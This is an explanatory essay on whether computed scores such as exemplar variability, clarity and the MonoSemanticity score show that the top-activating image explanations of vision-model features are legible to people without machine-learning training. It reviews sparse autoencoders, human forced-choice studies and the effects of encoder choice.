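# Can expert-side metrics such as exemplar variability show whether a visual explanation is legible to end users?

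## What the viewer is shown, and what it means for it to be legible

A vision model is a neural network that takes in images and turns them into labels, descriptions or other outputs. Its inner workings develop during training on large numbers of images and nobody designs them, so researchers have to investigate what a given part responds to. They usually collect the images that make that part respond most strongly and present them as its explanation. They then tend to grade the explanation with a computed score, most often for how alike the images are. It is unclear whether a good score means that a person with no training in machine learning can understand the explanation, let alone use it.

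Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people such explanations in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. On each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activate one feature of a vision model, along with a computer-generated picture and nine heatmaps. The participant had to describe the feature in one short sentence, then rate their confidence from one to five. The instructions warned that the answer need not be the main object in the photographs. For one feature, the obvious answer was "stingray", the main object, but the researchers thought "stingray's bulging eyes" described the feature better. A viewer can therefore see at a glance that the pictures belong together without knowing which of their shared properties the feature represents.

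### Features, activations and exemplars

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer contains many neurons. A neuron is a small calculation that outputs a number, its activation: a high number means a strong response to the image. The activations of all the neurons in a layer, taken together, mark a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, which researchers call activation space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a direction in that space, which amounts to a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. If the neurons have activations a₁(x) to aₙ(x) for an image x, a feature with weights w₁ to wₙ responds with

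f(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x).

With all the weight on one neuron, the feature simply is that neuron. The word "feature" covers both cases below.

To find a feature's top-activating exemplars, researchers run every image in a dataset through the model, record the feature's response to each, and keep the images with the highest responses. The number they keep is a matter of convention. Colin and colleagues showed nine, and Pach and colleagues (2025) showed sixteen in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*.

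Another, less visible choice is how to reduce a feature's activations to one number per image, since many current vision models cut each image into a grid of patches and the feature has one activation per patch. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the highest patch activation for some of their measurements and the average over patches when they pick images to explain a feature. Using the highest activation favours photographs with one small, strong trigger, while averaging favours photographs in which the feature responds over a wide area, so the same feature could get two rather different sets of exemplars.

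Photographs also contain whatever else was in front of the camera, so the exemplars for a feature that responds to wheels will show a lot of road. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a way to make synthetic images that are meant to avoid this problem. The method starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the feature's activation, changes the image slightly accordingly, and repeats. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany those causes.

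In practice, without added constraints, this method produces noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognisable, so researchers have to add constraints that push the picture towards something natural. The strongest constraints give the most photographic results, but then nobody can be sure what came from the model and what came from the constraint. A single synthetic picture can also mislead. One neuron's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. In a set of pictures generated to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which made fur texture the better guess. The dataset images supported that guess, and one of them showed a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

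A heatmap is an overlay that marks the regions of an image responsible for a model's output or a feature's response. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps from a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the response changes. A heatmap shows where the feature responds, but the viewer has to work out what is there. For the stingray, though, a heatmap might well direct the viewer to the eyes rather than the whole animal. According to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), practitioners use heatmaps and similar methods far more than synthetic visualizations, because they often need to explain the response to one particular image, such as one that the model has misclassified.

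### Features with several meanings

The viewer's task is easier when a feature is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one concept. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues describe the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a subtle quality shared by cats and cars, because the synthetic visualizations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets as separate triggers. A viewer who assumed that nine exemplars for this neuron had a single theme would look for one and not find it.

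The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe it as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. There are only as many perpendicular directions as there are neurons, so the extra features have to overlap, and overlapping features interfere when they are active together. Huben and colleagues point out that superposition therefore helps only if each feature is rarely active. Cat faces and car fronts can share a neuron with fairly little interference because most images contain neither.

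If that is right, the single meanings are still in the network and researchers have been looking along the wrong directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding better ones. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the larger one. Its first half turns an activation vector v into a much longer list of numbers φ(v), nearly all of them zero; its second half tries to rebuild v from that list. In the simplest version that Pach and colleagues describe, training minimises

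‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁,

where v̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises large or numerous entries in the list, and λ sets how much the second weighs against the first. Each entry in the long list is a new feature. Because the SAE can afford to use only a few at a time, the hope is that each will come to stand for one thing.

The lists can run to thousands of features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a language model into more than 4,000 features. Colin and colleagues extracted 7,680 features per model for most of the vision models they studied. The results can look very clean. Pach and colleagues contrast an original neuron that fired for things as varied as cellphones and rulers with an SAE feature that fired only for parrots.

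There are reasons to be cautious about what an SAE finds. The SAEs of Pach and colleagues accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the original activations with up to twenty features active at a time, and 31 per cent with only one. The features also depend somewhat on the random start. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model from a different start, and between 50 and 84 per cent of the features in the first had a reasonable match in the second, depending on the model. Chiaburu and colleagues add that a sparse, accurate rewriting of the activations does not guarantee that the pieces correspond to concepts a person would recognise. To check that, someone still has to look at the exemplars or compute something about them.

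### Exemplar variability and who computes it

Researchers most often compute some version of exemplar variability, which is how much a feature's top-activating exemplars differ from one another. This requires a measure of likeness between images, which usually comes from an encoder, a pretrained model that turns similar images into similar vectors. The exemplars' similarity is the average likeness over all pairs, and exemplar variability is one minus that average.

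Published metrics usually report similarity rather than variability. The score that Pach and colleagues propose, for example, averages the similarity between images, weighted by how strongly each image activates the feature, so a high score means low variability. Similarity here depends on the encoder used to compare the images. Theirs was DINOv2, which is itself a vision model with its own way of grouping images.

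Exemplar variability is an expert-side metric, a score that researchers compute from the model, the images or another model without asking the explanation's intended users. Other examples are how sparse an SAE's features are, how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations, and how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description of it. A metric can still be expert-side if it has been tested with people. Pach and colleagues compared their score with people's judgements, but researchers can now compute it for a new model without asking anyone.

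The people left out are end users, who use an AI system or are affected by it but have no training in machine learning. They may know a great deal about the subject matter. A radiologist who reads scans with a model's help is an end user, and so is her patient, but the engineer who debugs the model is not. These three people will differ a good deal in what they see as an obvious theme in nine chest X-rays.

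### Four things "legible" can mean

Legibility is how well a viewer can work out from an explanation what it is meant to convey, and use it. That leaves room for several standards, and researchers have tested people against quite different ones. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. The images look alike. Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of exemplars and asked which "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". A person can answer this well without any idea of what a feature is.
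2. The viewer can name the theme. The participants who wrote a sentence for Colin and colleagues were attempting this. It is harder than agreeing with a name that somebody else supplies. *VITAL* (2025), which presents a way of making synthetic visualizations easier to understand, reports a study in which 58 participants rated how well a picture fitted a given word, rated how well it matched reference photographs, and described a picture in their own words. As its authors note, the given word already gives away the answer. Only the free description shows whether the picture can do the work by itself.
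3. The viewer can predict the feature's response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, had participants choose which of two new images activates the feature more. In a second experiment Colin and colleagues had them click on the spot in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond.
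4. The viewer makes better decisions with the explanation than without it. The radiologist notices that the model has responded to a ruler in the picture, say, and overrides a diagnosis that she would otherwise have accepted.

The standards are ordered by how much they demand, but a feature can meet a later one while failing an earlier one. Colin and colleagues observe that a feature may respond in a predictable place yet be hard to describe, or be easy to name but hard to point to. A name can also fall short. Someone who settled on "dogs" for the fur neuron would have a sensible theme for most of the photographs but would get the spoon wrong.

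"Legibility" also has a narrower meaning, which comes from the study of text and data graphics. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this meaning in CUE, a model of how people come to understand an explanation. CUE divides understanding into three processes and pairs each with a property of the explanation. Legibility supports perception, and concerns whether the viewer can make out the parts. A heatmap in strong red and blue is legible, unlike one in pale yellow on white. Readability supports comprehension, and concerns how easily the viewer can take in the content once it is visible. A decision tree with twenty or more nested branches can be hard to take in even when it is sharp on the screen. Interpretability supports interpretation, in which the viewer connects the content to the reasons for the AI model's output.

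On that scheme, the nine stingray photographs are legible if they are large and sharp enough, readable if the viewer can form an idea of what they share, and interpretable if the viewer can tell what the shared thing has to do with the model's behaviour. In the sections that follow, "legibility" covers all three, which Labarta and colleagues would call understandability, and also the viewer's ability to use the explanation. The narrow sense still matters because exemplar variability doesn't measure it, so nine near-identical photographs get the same score at full size and at the size of a postage stamp.

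CUE also allows for differences between viewers by separating familiarity with display conventions, such as what the colours on a heatmap mean, from domain knowledge, which here includes knowledge of the data, the model and the explanation method. The radiologist knows the data well but may know nothing about the model or the explanation method. Labarta and colleagues concede that real viewers may go back and forth between the stages, or simply guess.

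### From similar images to a usable explanation

Treating low exemplar variability as evidence of legibility assumes that a feature whose exemplars vary little has one theme, that viewers will grasp a feature with one theme, and that viewers who grasp a feature can use it. These are empirical assumptions, and each could be false while the others hold.

High variability among the images does not rule out a single theme. *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron that responds to many kinds of ball, which vary in appearance but have an obvious theme. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a unit, presumably for yellow and black together, that is fairly easy to identify across diverse images. High variability may still be a warning sign, since the features on which Borowski and colleagues' participants did badly seemed to have diverse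 images. But some of those features also matched no human concept, or came with images that gave conflicting cues about which shared property to go by, and a similarity score would not distinguish these problems. Low variability can also make a theme hard to identify, because the more alike the images are, the more properties they share and the fewer the viewer can rule out. For example, nine images of stingrays have eyes in common, but also body shape, skin and probably a sandy background.

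Researchers hold three views on whether similarity among the images shows that an explanation is legible. The first is that similarity is enough. Pach and colleagues write that high similarity "indicates these images likely represent the same concept", and they treat a feature as interpretable when it represents a single clear concept. The second is that similarity alone may not be enough, but researchers can test a model in place of people, by having it predict a feature's activations from its explanation or choose between new images. The third is that only people can show whether an explanation is legible to people, and a computed score is at best a reason to expect that they will understand it.

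## The view that similar top images make a legible explanation

A viewer looking at a set of exemplars has to find what the images share and ignore what varies. If every photograph is a close-up of a koala, there is little to ignore. If the set mixes koalas, hockey players and plates of food, the viewer has to try one candidate theme after another, and there may be no theme to find. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that a theme can be hard to grasp because the images contain a lot of distracting background, or because the concept is so abstract that they look unrelated at first glance. In both cases the images differ a good deal, so a measure of their variability should detect the problem.

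The other half of the case is that human tests are impractical at scale. The main comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* covers sixty SAEs with about 920,000 features between them. Pach and colleagues paid people two cents an answer and put each question to three people, so asking just one question about every feature would have cost about $55,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, cite a price of $12,000 for one earlier set of human tests. They scored all 32,640 possible pairs of neurons in a layer of 256 to see whether adding two neurons together can give a more coherent feature than either neuron alone, and that is too many pairs to test with volunteers.

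A computed score can also be used while a model is still in development. Dreyer and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on large activations, and their clarity score for one, a ResNet34, rose from 45.0 to 60.2 per cent. Human tests would require a new round of recruitment for each such experiment.

These researchers check a score against human judgements on a sample and then rely on it everywhere else. Their case therefore depends on what the scores compute and how good the checks were.

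### What the scores compute

Klindt and colleagues call their score the Interpretability Index. For a feature u, they take the M images that activate it most, with M = 5, and compute

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ),

where both sums run over the M images. They describe this as the average similarity between pairs. As printed, it is M times the average and it also compares each image with itself, but M is the same for every feature, so the ranking of features doesn't change.

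The choice of sim matters much more. Of the three versions tested, one compares the average colour of two images. Another, LPIPS, compares the responses that the images produce inside an image classifier. The third checks whether the two images have the same category label. Five photographs of different red objects would be similar by colour but not by label, so a feature's Interpretability Index depends on which version is used. The evidence that the index tracks human judgement is limited. In a simulated version of a forced-choice test, LPIPS agreed with people's choices moderately well for the early layers of one network, and less well for later layers.

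The MonoSemanticity score of Pach and colleagues avoids fixing the number of images. Some features respond to many images and others to very few, so any fixed number will suit some features badly. They use every image in a large set and let the activations decide how much each one counts. First they rescale a feature's activations so that they run from 0 to 1, and write ãₙ for the rescaled activation on image n. Each pair of images then gets the weight rₙₘ = ãₙãₘ, which is high only if both images activate the feature strongly. With sₙₘ as the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for the two images (1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), the score is

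MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

The preprint's text describes an average weighted by activation, but its formula divides by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs among N images, rather than by the total weight. For a feature that rarely fires, the two results differ greatly. Suppose a feature responds fully to 50 copies of one photograph and not at all to the other 49,950 images in the set. Dividing by the total weight gives 1.00, and dividing by the number of pairs gives about one millionth. Pach and colleagues report scores as high as 1.00 for SAE features, which are built to fire rarely, so they almost certainly divided by the total weight.

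Even with the right denominator, a score can depend on very few images. If a feature responds to only two images, its score is the similarity between them, and a pair of duplicates would give it a perfect score. This may partly explain why the best feature reached 1.00 in each of the ten widest SAEs, while the average feature in the same SAEs scored between 0.03 and 0.18. The koalas and hockey players that illustrate the high end of the scale, at about 0.9, are far from typical.

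SemanticLens, the system that Dreyer and colleagues built, works with a fixed number of exemplars, usually between 20 and 50. It crops each image to the part that matters for the neuron, which removes some of the distracting background, and then passes the crops through an encoder. If the encoder's vectors for the n exemplars are v₁ to vₙ, then

clarity = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. Clarity is therefore exactly one minus exemplar variability. Dreyer and colleagues present it as a measure of how easy it is to grasp the common theme.

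They also give a faster way to compute it. If every vector has length 1 and v̄ is their average, then

clarity = [n / (n − 1)] × (‖v̄‖² − 1/n).

The average vector has length 1 when the vectors all point the same way, and it is shorter when they are scattered because they partly cancel. Clarity depends only on this length, so different arrangements of vectors have the same clarity if their averages are equally long.

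Because of this, clarity can't separate a feature with two distinct themes from a feature with one loose theme. For that, Dreyer and colleagues add a measure of polysemanticity. They split the exemplars into two groups with a standard clustering method, add up the vectors in each group, and compute

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(total of group 1, total of group 2).

If the two groups point in different directions, the score is close to 1.

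### Three features with four exemplars each

To see what each measure can detect, suppose three features have four exemplars each, so each feature has six pairs of images to compare.

| Feature | Similarity between pairs | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all six pairs at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| B | two pairs at 0.9, four pairs at 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| C | all six pairs at 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

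Feature A is the easy case because its four images show much the same thing. Feature B has two pairs of very similar images, such as two cat faces and two car fronts, but the pairs have nothing in common. Its clarity is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 6, or 0.37. In feature C, all the images are modestly and equally similar to each other, as four very different balls might be. Its clarity is also 0.37, although a viewer could well describe C as "balls" and would find no single word for B.

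Polysemanticity does separate B from C. For B, the clustering puts the cats in one group and the cars in the other. The two groups' totals have a dot product of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and each has a squared length of 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so the cosine between them is 0.4 / 3.8, about 0.11, and the polysemanticity is 0.89. The images for C have no natural division. If the clustering makes two pairs, the cosine is 1.48 / 2.74, about 0.54, and the polysemanticity is 0.46. If it splits them three to one, the polysemanticity is 0.51.

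Researchers need both clarity and polysemanticity. Four unrelated photographs with a similarity of 0.01 between every pair would have a polysemanticity of 0.98, which looks like an extreme case of B. Only the clarity of 0.01 shows that there are no tight groups. Even both numbers leave C uncertain, because its four images might all show balls, or they might be outdoor scenes that resemble one another a little for reasons unrelated to the feature.

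The MonoSemanticity score also depends on how strongly each image activates the feature. If all four images activate B equally, B scores 0.37, as before. If the cats activate it fully and the cars at a tenth of that strength, the pair of cats dominates the average and the score rises to 0.67, even though the four images are the same.

Real features for broad concepts also get low scores. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals. In this design, the first few features must reconstruct the model's activations on their own, which pushes them towards broad distinctions, and later features add detail. They sized the groups of features to match the levels of biological classification, from three kingdoms down to more than a thousand families. The average MonoSemanticity score was 0.06 in the broadest group and 0.24 in the most detailed. A feature for a whole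 class of animals has a single meaning, and a biologist could name it at once, but its exemplars will vary more than those of a feature for one family. Pach and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign of specialisation and leave the relation between broad and specialised concepts to later research.

That suggests a more modest view, in which high similarity may be good evidence that a feature has a theme people can find, but low similarity doesn't show that it lacks one. This would be enough for researchers who only want a supply of readable features, since they could skip the broad ones. It wouldn't justify using the average score to compare whole models, because a model with more broad features would look less legible than it is.

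### How far people's judgements agree with the scores

Pach and colleagues tested their score on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They put 1,000 questions to 71 people. For each question, three people compared the exemplars of two features and chose the set that looked more similar. The majority agreed with the score 79.0 per cent of the time. When the two scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7 per cent, not much better than a coin toss. It rose steadily with the difference and reached 93.5 per cent when the scores were 0.8 to 0.9 apart. (An appendix gives 100 per cent for that last group, which contained 63 pairs. The trend is the same either way.)

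The 79 per cent figure depends on which pairs of features the study used. It picked them so that small and large differences in score were about equally common, which is a sensible way to draw the curve but doesn't reflect the features a researcher would meet. In one of the SAEs it drew from, scores averaged 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, so no two features could differ by as much as 0.8. For two features picked at random, the difference would usually be small and agreement lower than 79 per cent. The study gives good support for using the score to tell a very coherent feature from an incoherent one, but much weaker support for using it to rank ordinary features.

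The participants saw sixteen photographs from the ImageNet training set, while the score used activations on all 50,000 images in the validation set. This difference could account for some of the disagreement, but it also shows that the agreement doesn't depend on scoring the same pictures that people saw. Even perfect agreement, though, would show only that the encoder's measure of similarity matches the participants' judgments.

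Dreyer and colleagues came closer to asking about legibility. They ran three studies on Mechanical Turk, each taking about fifteen minutes. In the clarity study, participants did 32 tasks with three questions each. They first chose the clearer of two grids of ten image crops, one from a single neuron and one from ten different neurons. Next they rated one grid on a five-point scale from "very unclear" to "very clear". Finally they chose the clearer of two grids that each came from a real neuron. The instructions told participants that each group had a common theme and asked how easy it was to understand or label, but did not require them to name it.

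The polysemanticity study had 28 tasks. Participants looked at twenty crops and reported whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Half of each task was a check, with crops either from one clear neuron or from a mixture of two. The remaining study was about similarity between neurons. In each of its fifty trials, participants saw three grids, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out.

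The computed measures agreed well with people's answers, with correlations above 0.74. The polysemanticity measure matched people's counts of themes better than clarity did, as expected from the example of features B and C. This is the best evidence for the view, because participants rated how easily they could find a theme, not just how alike the images were.

Two things weaken it. The first is that Dreyer and colleagues dropped results from anyone who did too badly on the questions with a known answer. In the clarity study, that meant anyone who picked the real neuron over the random mixture less than 70 per cent of the time. They kept 74 of 90 results for clarity, 85 of 108 for polysemanticity and 59 of 108 for similarity, or 218 of 306 altogether. Some filter like this is necessary because people on these sites often click through tasks as fast as they can. Dreyer and colleagues also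 paid the basic two dollars only to participants who did better than chance. But the filter can't distinguish a careless participant from a careful one who couldn't see what the images had in common, so the correlations leave out careful people for whom the explanation isn't legible.

The other result comes from the odd-one-out task, where people found the outlier 85.6 per cent of the time. A simple rule that treats the two grids with the most similar average vectors as the matching pair found it more than 97 per cent of the time. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that computed measures can be more reliable than people, though they grant that hurried participants are not a fair standard. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out which images belong together. But the gap is a problem if the aim is to find out whether a person can see that they belong together, because some participants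 either missed whatever the encoder used to match the grids or couldn't use it.

They also tried to predict which of these tasks people would find difficult, meaning those with under 65 per cent accuracy. Researchers would most want a warning about the difficult tasks, but the computed similarity predicted them less well than the participants' own ratings of their confidence and of how alike the grids looked.

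The neurons people saw all came from the last layer before the output in ready-made classifiers. Dreyer and colleagues report no ratings for the networks they trained with the penalty on activations, so the rise from 45.0 to 60.2 per cent is only in the computed score. A score that tracks human judgement in ordinary networks might stop doing so once researchers train networks to improve it.

### The encoder that decides which images are alike

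The MonoSemanticity score and clarity both use an encoder to measure how similar images are, and the values vary widely between encoders. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, argue that this makes such scores unreliable. Some encoders place nearly all their vectors in a narrow part of the space, so any two images score as fairly similar. In their measurements on a dataset of a hundred everyday categories, the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.33 for BLIP2, which are trained on images together with text, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which is trained on images alone.

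Feature C's clarity of 0.37 would therefore be below the average for random photographs with CLIP as the encoder, but well above it with DINOv3. Filus and Pokuciński also computed the MonoSemanticity score with each of the three models as encoder. The results followed the same order, with CLIP consistently giving the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, even for the same SAEs.

The appendix tables in Pach and colleagues show the same effect. The original neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. For the features of one SAE trained on that layer, the averages were 0.19 and 0.61. A researcher could mistake a score of 0.48 for a respectable result, even though neurons with no discernible theme average that much when the smaller CLIP is the encoder.

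Most of this difference, however, comes from the original neurons scoring differently under the two encoders. If the original neurons' score is set to zero and a perfect score to one, the SAE's features score about 0.18 with DINOv2 and 0.25 with CLIP. The two encoders still disagree, but by far less than in the raw scores.

Crowding also does little harm when researchers only rank features with a single encoder, because adding roughly the same amount to every score barely changes the order. Pach and colleagues checked their 1,000 human judgements against scores from both DINOv2 and CLIP and found nearly the same agreement with each. Dreyer and colleagues compared DINOv2 with three versions of CLIP and concluded that the newer, more capable CLIP models matched people's sense of similarity better. An encoder with crowded vectors can evidently still order images much as people do. The objection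 is strongest when someone compares scores across papers that used different encoders, or sets a fixed threshold above which a feature counts as interpretable.

Filus and Pokuciński propose to drop the outside encoder altogether. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its own average from training. To score a feature, they take the images on which it is active, draw up to 1,000 pairs of them at random, and compute for each pair

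overlap = |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|,

where P and Q are the sets of active features for the two images. The score is the average overlap. The name comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of the features that two things share and the features that only one of them has.

On this view, a feature with one meaning tends to be active alongside the same other features. Suppose a feature responds to wings. One photograph might activate features for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another might activate wings, beak, feathers and branch. They share three of the five features active in either one, an overlap of 0.6. If the wing feature also responded to car doors, a photograph of a bird and a photograph of a car might share only that feature. With four active features each, their overlap would be one in seven, or 0.14.

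The Tversky score agrees fairly well with the scores it is meant to replace. Its feature-by-feature correlation with the MonoSemanticity score was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3. For CLIP the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, and Filus and Pokuciński attribute the low values to CLIP's crowded vectors. They also compared their score with the variance of the images on which a feature is active, a measure closely related to exemplar variability. The correlations were all negative, between −0.45 and −0.94, so features with a high score tended to have less varied images. The Tversky score therefore measures roughly the same property as exemplar variability, and the doubts about broad concepts apply to it too, since a feature that responds to balls of every kind will be active on very varied images.

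The published examples where the two scores disagree favour the new Tversky score. One DINOv3 feature responded to a mixture of islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score rated the first feature higher, at 0.12 against 0.05, while the MonoSemanticity score gave both about 0.3, with the second slightly higher. Most people would probably agree with the Tversky ranking, though these are a few examples chosen to show a contrast.

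The drawback of dropping the encoder is that the SAE is then judged by its own features. If several of those features nearly always fire together, for whatever reason, images will share many active features and the scores will go up. Filus and Pokuciński recognise this risk and suggest checking the variance of the images. But they compute that variance from the vectors of the model that the SAE was trained on, which brings back the kind of measurement they wanted to avoid.

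Their most practical test was to delete features. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier to recognise categories from the SAE's features, switched off the features that mattered most for a category, and measured how far accuracy fell. If each feature has a single meaning, removing a few should sharply reduce accuracy for one category. In SAEs trained on CLIP, the average Tversky score predicted the drop better than the MonoSemanticity score did when they removed four features, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.65. When they removed 32, neither score predicted it. In SAEs trained on DINOv3, the MonoSemanticity score was slightly better throughout.

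A deletion test shows how a concept is spread across an SAE's features, which is useful for anyone who wants to alter the model. Neither this test nor the other four evaluations by Filus and Pokuciński involve a viewer. The closest they came was inspecting the top images themselves. Pach and colleagues said they would release their 1,000 human judgements so that others could test new scores against them, but the Tversky score has not yet been tested this way.

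## The view that a model can take the test in place of people

A feature can get a high clarity or MonoSemanticity score without anyone having used its exemplars for a task. Other researchers, and some of the same ones, instead call a feature legible if people who have seen its exemplars can predict how it will respond to a new image. These predictions can be scored as right or wrong. The researchers argue that a model can do the task in people's place, as long as it scores high and low on the same features as people do.

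### The forced-choice test

The task is usually some version of the forced-choice test that Borowski and colleagues introduced in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In its later form it has five steps:

1. Researchers pick a feature and rank a large set of photographs by how strongly each one activates it. In a convolutional network, the feature is usually a channel, which looks for the same pattern at every position in the image, and its activation is the average over all positions.
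2. They take the strongest and the weakest photographs. For twenty trials they need 200 from each end. The 180 most extreme serve as reference images and the other 20 as test images, or queries.
3. The participant sees nine weak reference images on the left, nine strong ones on the right, and two queries in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
4. The participant picks the query that they think activates the feature more, with a confidence rating from one to three. The screen then shows the right answer.
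5. The feature's score is the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Participants don't have to name a theme, so a good score shows only that they can predict how the feature responds to extreme images.

Borowski and colleagues tested whether synthetic visualizations help people more than photographs do, using ten participants and features from InceptionV1. Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images they did little better than chance, so they must have relied on the images and not on a general hunch about what activates a network.

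In a second experiment, 23 people were 91 per cent accurate with photographs and 72 per cent accurate with synthetic images. Accuracy also depended on presentation, and was only 73 per cent when participants saw a single strong photograph and no weak ones. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, although the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

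These are best-case figures, because Borowski and colleagues took the queries from the extremes to get an upper bound on how much the images can help. When they went through the results feature by feature, they were often surprised that participants had chosen the right image, and they couldn't tell how. Participants may have worked by elimination, noticing that the other query resembled the weak images.

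Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on a much larger scale. They recruited more than 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 features from nine networks. About 76,000 of those answers passed every quality check. About thirty people judged each feature, so the measured accuracy for each one is still a rough estimate. If people's true accuracy on a feature is 80 per cent, the measured figure will be off by more than seven points about a third of the time.

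With photographs, accuracy was around 80 per cent for all nine networks. The newest did no better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old. Accuracy was lower with synthetic images for every network on which the researchers tried them, and it fell sharply when the queries were only slightly less extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to compare networks, and write that explaining decisions to end users was not their main concern.

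They also used the human scores to test two expert-side metrics. They expected people to do better on features whose response peaks in one small part of the image, and on features that respond to few images, but neither measure was reliably related to how well people did. The result for the second measure casts doubt on treating sparse activation as a sign of legibility, though these were ordinary units and not SAE features.

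Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 features this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann and colleagues published their data partly so that others could build an automatic substitute for the participants.

### A similarity measure as the participant

The simplest substitute picks whichever query looks more like the strong exemplars. Klindt and colleagues built one on LPIPS, one of the similarity measures that they tried in their Interpretability Index. For a query x and exemplars x₁ to x₉, they compute

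closeness(x) = max sim(x, xₖ),

where the maximum runs over the nine exemplars. The simulated participant chooses the query with the higher value, so it needs only one exemplar that looks right.

They compared its choices with those people had made for features of a ResNet50. They report agreement as AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The highest AUC was 0.71, and the match was good only in two early layers, where features tend to respond to simple patterns such as stripes and colours.

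Klindt and colleagues call this a good first proxy for human perception, but they don't use the simulated test as their main score. The simulated participant often gets every trial right, so many features tie at a perfect score and can't be ranked. They use the test instead to support their Interpretability Index. That support is indirect, because the human answers concerned a network trained on ImageNet, while most of the features they later scored came from one trained on CIFAR-10, a different set of images.

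### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turn the comparison into a probability. Let E⁺ be the nine strong reference images, E⁻ the nine weak ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the strong and weak queries. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a query and the images in a set. Then

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻),

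Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻),

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

Each Δ measures how much closer a query is to the strong images than to the weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so p is the probability that the model chooses correctly. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over twenty trials. The constant α sets the model's confidence. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it to 5 per cent of the human data and got 0.16.

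The formula can't be quite right as printed. It multiplies Δ₊ − Δ₋ by 0.16, but their similarity measure, DreamSim, is a cosine, so the difference is never more than 4 and p would stay below 0.66. Yet they report scores of 0.99. Those scores would make sense if they divided by 0.16 instead. Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong images and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the weak query has 0.35 and 0.40. The difference is then 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.2, and σ(2.2) is 0.90.

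Writing out the difference shows what the model is doing:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = s(q⁺, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺).

The strong query is one of the feature's top images, so on average the first term is the similarity among top images, or one minus exemplar variability. The second term is the same similarity for the weakest images, and the last two measure how similar the two groups are. So a model that takes the forced-choice test this way is still computing exemplar variability, but it adds a comparison with images that don't activate the feature.

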